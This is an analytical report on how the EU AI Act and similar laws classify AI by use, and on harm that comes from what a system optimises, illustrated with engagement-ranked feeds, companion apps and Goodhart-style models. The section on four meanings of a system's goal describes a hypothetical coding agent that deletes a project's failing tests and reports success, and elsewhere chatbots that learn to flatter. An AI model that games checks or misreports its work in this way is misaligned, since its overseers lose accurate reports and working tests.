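# Use-based AI risk classification and harms from what a system optimises

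## How are AI systems sorted by use, and what does it mean for one to optimise something?

Use-based classification assigns an artificial intelligence (AI) system a risk level based on the field and task in which people use it. Software that screens job applicants falls under strict rules, while software that suggests songs falls under few or none, even if the two share much of their code. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. Its critics argue that some harms come instead from the quantity that developers build a system to maximise, such as minutes spent in an app, approval from users or a score on a test. Developers can build systems in any field to maximise the same quantity, so on this view a list of fields will keep missing this source of harm.

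### Why regulators sort by risk

Risk-based regulation is older than AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers believed that over-regulation was holding industry back. Regulators seldom have the staff to inspect everything, so they concentrate on areas where a failure would do the most harm and leave the rest largely alone. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, on whom Fry draws, divide the work into five tasks: identifying who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and tying each category to rules and resources. In European meat inspection, for example, regulators measure the risk to public health by bacteria such as salmonella, and inspectors examine an animal or carcass further if it shows a warning sign.

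AI has no direct measure of risk comparable to a bacterial count, so legislators have to estimate harm in advance, usually from its severity and likelihood. Severity depends heavily on the task. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard intuition that a system recommending products to consumers may affect human welfare less than one helping to choose job candidates or treatments. Legislators write this intuition into law through use-based lists, and the critics dispute it.

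*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the legislator set the AI Act's risk levels from the top down. The Act prohibits some practices, places the heaviest duties on a class of high-risk systems, and puts everything else in a residual class. Much of the high-risk class is defined by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Annex III lists eight areas, with specific uses in each. Critics sometimes overlook the practical advantage that a company can work out its system's class before selling it, and an inspector can check the answer without examining the model's internals. Fry objects that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, so talk of "risk" suggests a precision that does not exist.

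### Other ways of sorting

Mökander and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems and found three models. A Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether something counts as an AI system. A Ladder ranks systems by potential for harm. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one in 2018 with five levels, from no special measures up to a ban. A Matrix describes each system along several dimensions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses four in its framework: context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. Schemes that describe systems more fully are harder to apply and become outdated sooner. The draft AI Act used a Switch to define which systems it covered and a Ladder to set the duties that applied to them.

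A Ladder can rank systems by something other than use, such as capability (what they are able to do) or the amount of computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure and known before release, which is why the AI Act relies on it in a separate tier for the largest general-purpose models. Mökander and colleagues argue that criteria based on capability should last longer than criteria based on one technical design or one specific use, such as facial recognition. But neither measure would distinguish between two equally capable systems, trained with the same computing power, that maximise quite different things.

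None of the OECD subdimensions that Mökander and colleagues list (sector, scale, type of user, quality of data, type of model and so on) covers what the system maximises, though a Matrix could include a column for it. The closest idea in their article is "goal freedom", the extent to which a system's goals are known and stable, which they mention as one factor in its potential for harm.

### Objectives, proxies and engagement

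Here, an objective is the quantity developers use to score and select a system's outputs or behaviour. Optimisation means adjusting the outputs, or the model that produces them, to raise that score. Developers often can't directly measure what people care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope will rise and fall with it.

Engagement is the most familiar proxy. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and former platform staff, defines it as the actions users take on recommended items, such as clicks, likes, comments, reposts and watch time. The report contrasts engagement with long-term user value, meaning what people would want on reflection. The two often agree, but a post can get high engagement and have little value to users, since people also comment on posts they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's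 parent company, wrote in 2018 that posts draw more engagement as they get closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when users later say they did not like them.

European law distinguishes an AI system's objectives from its use. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", and a recital adds that these may differ from the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that objectives are internal to the system and the intended purpose is external. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. But accurate answers are what the company hopes for. If the developers tuned the assistant on thumbs-up ratings from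 staff, its objective in the stricter sense was those ratings, and accuracy counted only as far as staff noticed it.

### How a feed scores, ranks and learns

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them a user will see. The social network X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code for its main feed, so its version can serve as the example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed the 2025 release from the user's screen back to its sources. In outline, the software works like this:

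1. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere that match the user's interests.
2. Machine-learning models predict, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on.
3. A formula combines the predictions into one score, and the software ranks the posts by that score.
4. Filters, some of which run before the ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the software mixes in advertisements.
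5. The user reacts or scrolls past. Records of such behaviour become training data for the models in step 2.

The formula in step 3 is a weighted sum, S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the value the platform assigns to it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights in X's 2023 release were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The paper distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement about what to aim for.

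In August 2026 X published new weights that lowered a reply's weight to 5.0. The table applies the old and new reply weights to two posts with invented probabilities, holds the other two weights fixed and leaves out all other reactions.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a retweet | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5, later 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
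| Score with replies at 13.5 | | 0.385 | **0.440** |
| Score with replies at 5.0 | | **0.300** | 0.185 |

Post B ranks first under the old weight, and Post A ranks first under the new one. The forecasts did not change. The use did not change either, because this is still the same feed on the same network, with the same intended purpose.

Platforms also optimise through their choice of which changes to keep, not only through their ranking formulas. They test a change on some users and compare the results with the rest, a method called A/B testing. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new way of finding candidate videos for TikTok, cites as evidence of success rises of about 4.1 per cent in engagement with the type of content concerned and about 0.01 per cent in engagement overall. A company that keeps only the changes that raise engagement in such tests is maximising engagement,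 whatever its ranking code contains.

Some people in the industry object to this picture. In a Lawfare article, a group that includes members of Instagram's policy staff argues that ranking also depends on freshness, relevance and users' survey answers, and that a company that wants its platform to last has to look beyond engagement. Moehring and colleagues agree that platforms often combine these factors, but still call maximising predicted engagement one of the most common designs in the industry. These claims can both be true, but "optimises engagement" is then a matter of degree, which makes it an awkward basis for a legal category.

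### Four things people call the goal

Arguments about what a system is "for" often confuse four different things. These are easiest to tell apart in an agent, an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with limited supervision. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) imagines a coding agent whose user tells it to clean up a repository, the folder that holds a software project. The agent deletes the project's tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The right-hand column below adds details that Chang doesn't specify.

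| | What it is | Where it comes from | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The use the provider says the system is for | Instructions, marketing, technical documents | Help programmers maintain software |
| Objective | The quantity that scores its behaviour in training, or its outputs in ranking | The developer's engineers | Share of automated checks passed |
| Instruction | The request at run time | The user, or the business that runs the system | "Clean up the repository" |
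| Learned goal | What the trained system in fact pursues | A by-product of training | Perhaps: leave nothing behind that reports a failure |

Any of the last three rows could explain the deleted tests. The instruction was vague. The objective may have rewarded a clean report regardless of how the agent produced it. Or the objective may have been sound, but training still produced a system that pursues something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also distinguishes poorly specified objectives from learned objectives that diverge from what designers intended. Each fault needs a different fix. A regulator can read the stated purpose, but would have to find the objective in the developer's training code and infer the learned goal from the system's behaviour. The European Commission guidelines describe something close to a learned goal, "implicit objectives",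 which can be deduced from a system's behaviour and may arise from its training data.

The four are easier to tell apart in a feed, because users give almost no instruction beyond opening the app and the ranking formula is written down somewhere. Confusing them does damage when the system is a chatbot or an agent.

### Harm from success

Objective-driven harm is harm caused by a system successfully maximising an objective that leaves out something important. Chang makes the case with social media, where the objective is engagement. Engagement measures what the user does now and what the platform gains. It leaves out the user's long-term health, the vulnerability of adolescents and the effects on people who never use the app. If outrage holds attention, a system optimising for engagement will favour outrage. Chang sees the same pattern in chatbots that learn to flatter because their training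 rewards approval. Chang's position paper argues from cases, several of them stylised, so it defines the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

A video feed might hurt a fourteen-year-old in at least four ways. One is error, as when a classifier mistakes a violent clip for a cartoon. Another is bias, as when the ranking systematically buries videos by people who share the viewer's accent. A third is misuse, as when a swindler buys fake clicks to push a scam to the top. In the fourth, every clip is harmless and the system correctly predicts what the viewer will watch next, but the viewer is still watching at three in the morning. Moehring and colleagues put this last kind under the heading of harmful use of a product even where no single item is objectionable.

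A rough way to distinguish the fourth case from the first is to ask whether better predictions would remove the harm. They would correct the error in the first case, but the feed would still keep the fourteen-year-old up until four. The fourth case is harder to separate from bias, because a badly chosen proxy can disadvantage a group, and that harm belongs under both headings. Some existing lists of AI risks have no category for harm caused by a system's objective. One reproduced in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has separate entries for systems that perform incorrectly, misuse by outsiders, and systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. A feed designed to maximise watch time fits none of these.

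### The criticism in two strengths

Two comparisons show why the critics think AI systems should not be sorted by use. In the first, two short-video feeds have the same audience and stated purpose, but one ranks clips by how many minutes the user will probably watch, and the other by how the user would probably answer the question "Was this worth your time?" A use-based list puts both in the same category. In the second, an online shop, a language tutor and a companion app (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner) are all tuned to maximise the chance that the user comes back tomorrow, but a use-based list puts them in three different categories. All three may end up using much the same tactic, with the shop showing countdown offers, the tutor making the user feel guilty about a broken streak and the companion sulking when the user says goodnight.

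The weak form of the criticism is that some systems that cause objective-driven harm fall outside every use on the list. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives a general reason to expect such gaps. Fixed classes depend on a system having clear boundaries and behaving much the same in every context, but in practice companies repurpose and recombine their systems, and can split or rebrand a product to stay out of a class. A legislator who accepts this criticism can still classify systems by use and fill the gaps by adding entries, such as one for companion apps, without mentioning objectives.

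The strong form of the claim is that a system's objective predicts harm better than its use does. This is an empirical claim and could be false. If it is true, changing a feed's objective without changing its use should change the harm substantially, and systems with the same objective should cause similar harms in different fields. Scandals about engagement-driven feeds cannot establish the claim, however many there are, because they don't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the use.

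Mökander and colleagues point out that technically similar systems can have very different consequences depending on where people use them, which is a serious reason to doubt the strong form. A pushy companion may do a lonely person much more harm than a pushy shop does by costing its customers money. Perhaps the objective mostly determines the kind of harm and the use determines its severity, in which case the strong form is half right and a regulator would have to know both.

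## Which optimisation harms fall outside the EU AI Act's list of uses?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks job applicants, but not short-video feeds, text-only companion chatbots or an online shop's recommendations. What a system maximises does not affect whether it is on the list. The Act therefore applies its heaviest duties to harm from what a system optimises only where that harm arises in a listed field.

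### The classification test

The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, classifies the system, and market surveillance authorities can check the result. The provider first determines whether the software is an AI system at all. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and this is where the Act mentions objectives. Recital 12, which distinguishes objectives from the intended purpose, takes up a sentence from an amendment Parliament adopted in 2023. Objectives play no part in the rest of the classification.

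The rest of this section depends mostly on the concept of intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the specific context and conditions of use. A company's advertisements and manual both count in determining that purpose, so the company can't safely promise different things in each. But it writes both, so the intended purpose still depends on the company's own description of its system.

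*Article 6*, in the updated copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. An education system, for example, must match one of the uses listed under education to qualify by this route.

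Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Personalised feeds do this constantly, but the profiling rule applies only to systems already on the list.

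The table runs some invented systems through the test.

| System | What it might maximise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Resemblance to past hires | High-risk (employment) |
| Targeting of job advertisements | Clicks | High-risk (employment) |
| Targeting of holiday advertisements | Clicks | Not listed |
| Short-video feed | Watch time | Not listed |
| Text-only companion app | Return visits | Not listed |
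| Companion app that reads emotions from the voice | Return visits | High-risk (biometrics) |
| Language tutor for self-study | Unbroken daily streaks | Usually not listed |

The two advertising systems could be the same software with the same objective. The two companion apps differ in that only one uses a microphone, which matters because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers from typed messages that its user is lonely, and uses this to bring the user back, does not meet the definition.

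Once a system is classified as high-risk, Annex IV of the Act requires its provider to describe in a technical file what the system "is designed to optimise for". The phrase dates from the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Companies whose systems are not high-risk do not have to write this file.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

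### The entry that Parliament wanted

The legislators came close to putting social media feeds on the list of high-risk uses. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text, later printed in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), includes a new point 8(ab) for Annex III that would have classified as high-risk the AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, "very large" means having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

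In an accompanying recital, Parliament justified the proposed entry by the number of people who use these platforms and by their influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. It did not mention watch time or engagement. The entry was therefore use-based, and would have treated a feed ranked by predicted watch time the same as one ranked by whether users thought their time was well used. It would also have left out games, streaming services and any companion app, however many users they had.

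It is less clear how much the entry would have changed. The recital listed the duties that would follow, including data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A feed that predicts watch time very well is accurate and may be robust. The Act's general duty to manage risks to health would have had more effect, because a platform would have had to consider foreseeable harm from a feed that worked as designed. Parliament also wanted every high-risk system's technical file to contain an easily intelligible description of its "main optimisation goal or goals".

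Both the entry on feeds and this separate description were dropped in the negotiations with the member states. The recitals of the final Act don't explain why, but recital 118 comes closest. Under it, AI models embedded in very large platforms are already subject to the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act, and the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant new risks emerge. The most likely motive was therefore to avoid regulating the same systems twice. Parliament had also seen the overlap, but had concluded instead that the two laws should complement each other, with the same authorities enforcing both.

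### Why the gap is hard to close

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects within a few months. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within one of Annex III's existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

A companion app fails the first condition, so the evidence of harm isn't considered. A feed would also struggle to meet it. Parliament could place feeds under "democratic processes" because it was writing the law, but the Commission would have to argue that a video feed is *intended to be used* in democratic processes, and no platform advertises its feed that way. The same problem already affects an existing entry in the Act, which covers systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour.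 A feed that sways voters because angry posts hold their attention does so without being intended to.

Under Article 7(2) the Commission must weigh, among other things, the intended purpose, how widely people use the system, the data it processes and the harm it has caused or could cause. The criteria do not include what the system maximises, though the Commission could still consider this indirectly, as an explanation of why harm is likely.

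Adding a new area to Annex III requires new legislation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to review the area headings, and any proposal would then go through Parliament and the Council. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but legislation can move faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 and the legislators signed it the following July, though they left Annex III and Article 7 unchanged.

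### The Commission's review of May 2026

The European Commission must assess each year whether to change the uses in Annex III or the list of banned practices. Its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is the fullest official response so far to the complaint that the list has gaps. It draws on talks with member states, a public consultation and a search of reported AI incidents.

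Most member states saw no need for changes, largely because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. The consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and seven from universities. About a fifth of respondents proposed new uses or areas, and slightly more than a tenth proposed new bans. According to the report, "a substantial number" of respondents were content with the existing lists, but a footnote shows that this includes everyone who left the question blank.

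Officials took the incidents from an OECD database that collects reports of AI harm, mostly from the media. They sorted all 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 by the part of the law that seemed to apply. The shares below come from the report, except the last two, which are calculated from its statement that about 30 per cent of incidents deserved closer study and that two-thirds of those concerned banned or possibly bannable practices.

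| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy breaches, copyright disputes, military uses |
| AI in regulated products | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Covered by transparency duties | Not given | Deepfakes without a watermark |
| Hypothetical risks | Not given | Cases in which no harm had occurred |
| Possibly a banned practice, or similar to one | About 20% | Nude deepfakes, scams, emotion recognition at work |
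| Within an Annex III area | About 10% | Police facial recognition, fraud flags on housing benefit |

The closer study found that the existing bans did not cover AI systems that generate nude images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. Political disinformation fell within an Annex III area but matched no use listed there. Addictive design and AI companions were not among the problems officials flagged from the incidents. People raised them in the consultation, and one member state raised self-help chatbots.

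That is weak evidence that they do little harm. A database built from news reports records events, such as the faking of a nude image of a schoolgirl. A feed that deprives a million teenagers of half an hour's sleep a night produces no dated event for a newspaper to report. The sorting was also partly circular. Officials studied an incident further only if it might involve a banned practice or fell under an existing Annex III heading, so an incident in a field that the Act does not list could not count as evidence for listing it. The European Commission concedes that the database is incomplete and unverified, and that many summaries were too short to classify with confidence. The report therefore mostly uses phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of counts, and readers cannot find out how many of the 3,791 incidents involved a feed or a companion.

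On the systems that matter most to the critics, the report reaches these conclusions:

- **Addictive design.** The Act's bans already cover the most harmful cases, and consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others. It remains "an important area of concern", which the Commission will monitor.
- **AI companions.** They may fall under the bans if they manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities, and they count as high-risk if they use emotion recognition. Users must also learn that they are talking to a machine. The Commission will collect more evidence, given how fast these products are spreading.
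- **Self-help chatbots.** Those that meet the definition of a medical device face the strict rules for such devices. Most of the others, which companies present as tools for wellbeing, fit none of the uses in Annex III. The Commission wants to see how the present rules work before it considers an amendment.

The report also covers AI for independent learning, the category that includes the language tutor in the table above. It concludes that most such systems don't pose a comparable risk, because evidence of serious harm is limited and the search found no incidents. That conclusion may well be correct, but it relies on the same database.

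The Commission doesn't deny the gap, and describes an example in its own account of self-help chatbots. It argues that the bans and other laws deal with the worst cases, and that the rest can wait until there is evidence.

### Do the bans catch the worst cases?

The argument rests mainly on two clauses. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour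 and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Both clauses apply where a system has the distortion as its objective "or the effect", so a platform cannot defend itself by showing that it only sought to increase watch time. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025, accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded them. They also give critics a substantive answer on products aimed at children. Their example is a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The guidelines treat this as exploiting a vulnerability due to age, and list lost sleep and poor school results among the harms.

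The case that a product illegally exploits a vulnerability gets weaker as the product becomes more ordinary. For example, a fourteen-year-old may still be watching harmless clips at three in the morning. Age is a vulnerability listed in the Act, and under the guidelines duration and cumulative effects help determine whether harm is significant, so months of lost sleep might qualify. But the platform would reply that its feed exploits the viewer's taste in videos rather than their age, and works the same way on people of forty. It's hard to predict whether that defence would succeed.

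If the viewer is forty, only Article 5(1)(a) is left, and it requires someone to identify a manipulative technique. Ranking clips by predicted watch time shows people things they want to see next. Critics would call this manipulation when it overrides what the viewer would choose on reflection, but a court could equally see it as good service. Lonely adults who use a companion app are in a similar position. Loneliness is not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, and its examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. A companion app might count as manipulative if it pleads with users not to log off, but probably not if it is only charming and always available.

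Proof is another obstacle. In its discussion of scams, the European Commission notes that the bans require a plausible causal link between the harm and the use of the AI system. That link is easier to show for a scam, which involves a victim, a payment and a fake voice, than for a year of poor sleep, where the feed is one of several possible causes.

Even read generously, the two clauses could not replace the high-risk class. The provider of a high-risk system can keep selling it but must assess and reduce risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A banned product has to leave the market, and the fine can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. An authority that has no milder measure under the Act has good reason to reserve a ban for extreme cases. Authorities have also had little time to enforce the bans, since the enforcement rules have applied only since August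 2026. For AI systems that are part of a very large platform, the amended Act makes the AI Office, a department of the Commission, responsible for enforcement.

Since the review, the EU has shown that it can regulate AI systems on more than the provider's stated purpose. In July 2026 legislators banned nude-image generators, which the Act had not previously covered. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban covers systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider can therefore break the law even if its instructions describe an ordinary photo editor. The new test is based on a system's output rather than on what the system maximises. A similar rule could be drafted for compulsive use, though compulsive use is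 harder to recognise than a nude image.

### Chatbots and agents with many uses

The list of uses is hardest to apply to a product with no particular use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this by using the provider's own materials to determine the system's intended purpose. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for nearly anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not exempt the system if the company's examples or marketing promote them.

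This is broad enough that it could cover some assistants that millions of people use to talk about their lives, but for a reason unrelated to flattery. A chatbot trained on user approval would become high-risk because somebody might use it to screen job applicants. Its provider could take it out of that class by clearly ruling out that use in all its materials, without changing how much the chatbot flatters people. The draft also covers complex and agentic systems, according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. If the rule for general-purpose systems also applies to agents, a coding agent whose provider consistently limits it to software maintenance stays outside the high-risk class, even if it has learned to delete the tests it fails.

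The draft repeats the Article 25 rule that a business takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the *intended purpose* of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. Changing the system's objective has no such consequence. For example, when X cut the weight of a reply in its feed, this could change the order of posts but not the feed's legal class.

These guidelines are not binding. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the draft only came out on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. No final text seems to have appeared by early December.

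The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not depend on use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks; the language models behind chatbots are examples. Its provider must document it, and the documentation must also state what the model is designed to optimise for. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then also test the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission-approved code of practice for these providers lists harmful manipulation among the risks to examine.

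For a large chatbot trained on approval, this is probably the most useful part of the Act, because the provider has to look at how the model behaves across uses. It does much less about the other examples. The models that rank a video feed are not general-purpose models. A small company that builds an AI companion on someone else's model and tunes it for return visits usually won't count as the provider of that model, and the model's provider may not know about the tuning.

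### Colorado's list and Ebers's objection

Colorado's 2024 AI law also classified systems by use. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in fields including education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. As passed, the law excluded feeds and companions even more firmly than the EU's does. A feed makes thousands of small decisions for a user, but none of them is consequential in this sense. The law mainly addressed discrimination, so a system that harmed everyone equally would have satisfied its central duty. In 2025, after long disputes over the law's cost to businesses, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026.

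Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, raises a more general objection in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based, because legislators fixed its categories in advance, on little empirical evidence and without weighing a system's benefits against its risks. A regulator who took risk seriously would assess each case individually, and could find a listed system harmless or an unlisted one dangerous.

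The Commission's review gives this objection some support. Officials declined to add new uses because they lacked evidence of harm, but nobody had searched for the same kind of evidence on the listed uses before the Act was passed. Critics of engagement-driven products can use only part of this argument, because Ebers worries at least as much about rules that are too strict, and a category for "systems that maximise engagement" would be one more class fixed in advance. It would group a harmless crossword app that counts return visits with an AI companion that keeps its user from going to bed.

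## Why can maximising a measurable stand-in cause harm in any field of use?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and it applies well beyond computing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

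The law gives critics of use-based classification a reason to expect similar harm in a shop, a school and a feed. But it is only a rule of thumb, and nobody can use it to predict how much harm will occur or when none will. Researchers have built mathematical models for that purpose.

### Why the omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who hands a task to a machine. They assume that:

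- The person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy includes some of the attributes and omits at least one.
- The machine keeps raising the proxy as far as it can go, and has no other aim.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the machine isn't hostile to what the proxy omits, because spending the resources elsewhere raises its score.

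Their example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table uses invented starting values and a floor of zero.

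| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the original feed neglected revenue and quality. It later does damage, but anyone watching only the proxy sees steady improvement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, welfare eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

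An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like if trade-offs between attributes eventually become bad, for instance because each further gain is worth less than the last, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

### A catalogue with two kinds of item

An invented catalogue shows the effect with simpler arithmetic. Half its items are type A, which hold a user's attention for 3 minutes and have a benefit of −1. The other half are type B, which hold attention for 2 minutes and have a benefit of +2. The system must fill ten slots and scores items by minutes of attention.

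| How the system fills each slot | Minutes of attention | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | +5 |
| The more engaging of two random draws | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| The most engaging of four random draws | 29.4 | −8.1 |
| Always type A | 30 | −10 |

With two draws, the system selects type B only if both draws are type B, which happens a quarter of the time. With four draws, all four must be type B, which happens one time in sixteen. The user loses three points of benefit for each extra minute of attention. Attention rises by only a fifth from the top of the table to the bottom, so a modest gain in the proxy can accompany a large loss of benefit.

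The items could instead be lessons, where type A is an easy quiz that keeps a pupil tapping and type B is a harder exercise that teaches something. They could also be shop offers, where type A is a bargain that people browse for longer and later regret, or chatbot replies, where type A flatters the user and prolongs the conversation. Every number in the table would stay the same, because the selection rule uses only the minutes.

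The example assumes that the more engaging items are the worse ones. If the two benefits were swapped, filling every slot with type A would give the user +20, the best possible result. The arithmetic shows that this harm can arise in any field, but whether it does depends on how attention and benefit are related in that field, which somebody has to measure.

### Users who act against their own preferences

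Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can fail to learn what benefits its users from records of what they do, even if its only aim is to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

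In their model, each user has impulses and considered preferences, and these can conflict. If an item appeals to the user's impulses, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the user decides on reflection whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the user, on reflection.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time.
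- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more on reflection.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. Until the user has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. The averages for a whole session are therefore:

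Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Users who expect a negative net benefit don't visit at all. The table applies the formulas to invented values, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mostly worthwhile | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | **7** |
| Mostly moreish | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | **1** |
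| More moreish still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The worthwhile and the moreish content produce the same average session length. Exchanging p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so even with a billion recorded sessions, a platform could not tell from their lengths alone which kind of content it was showing.

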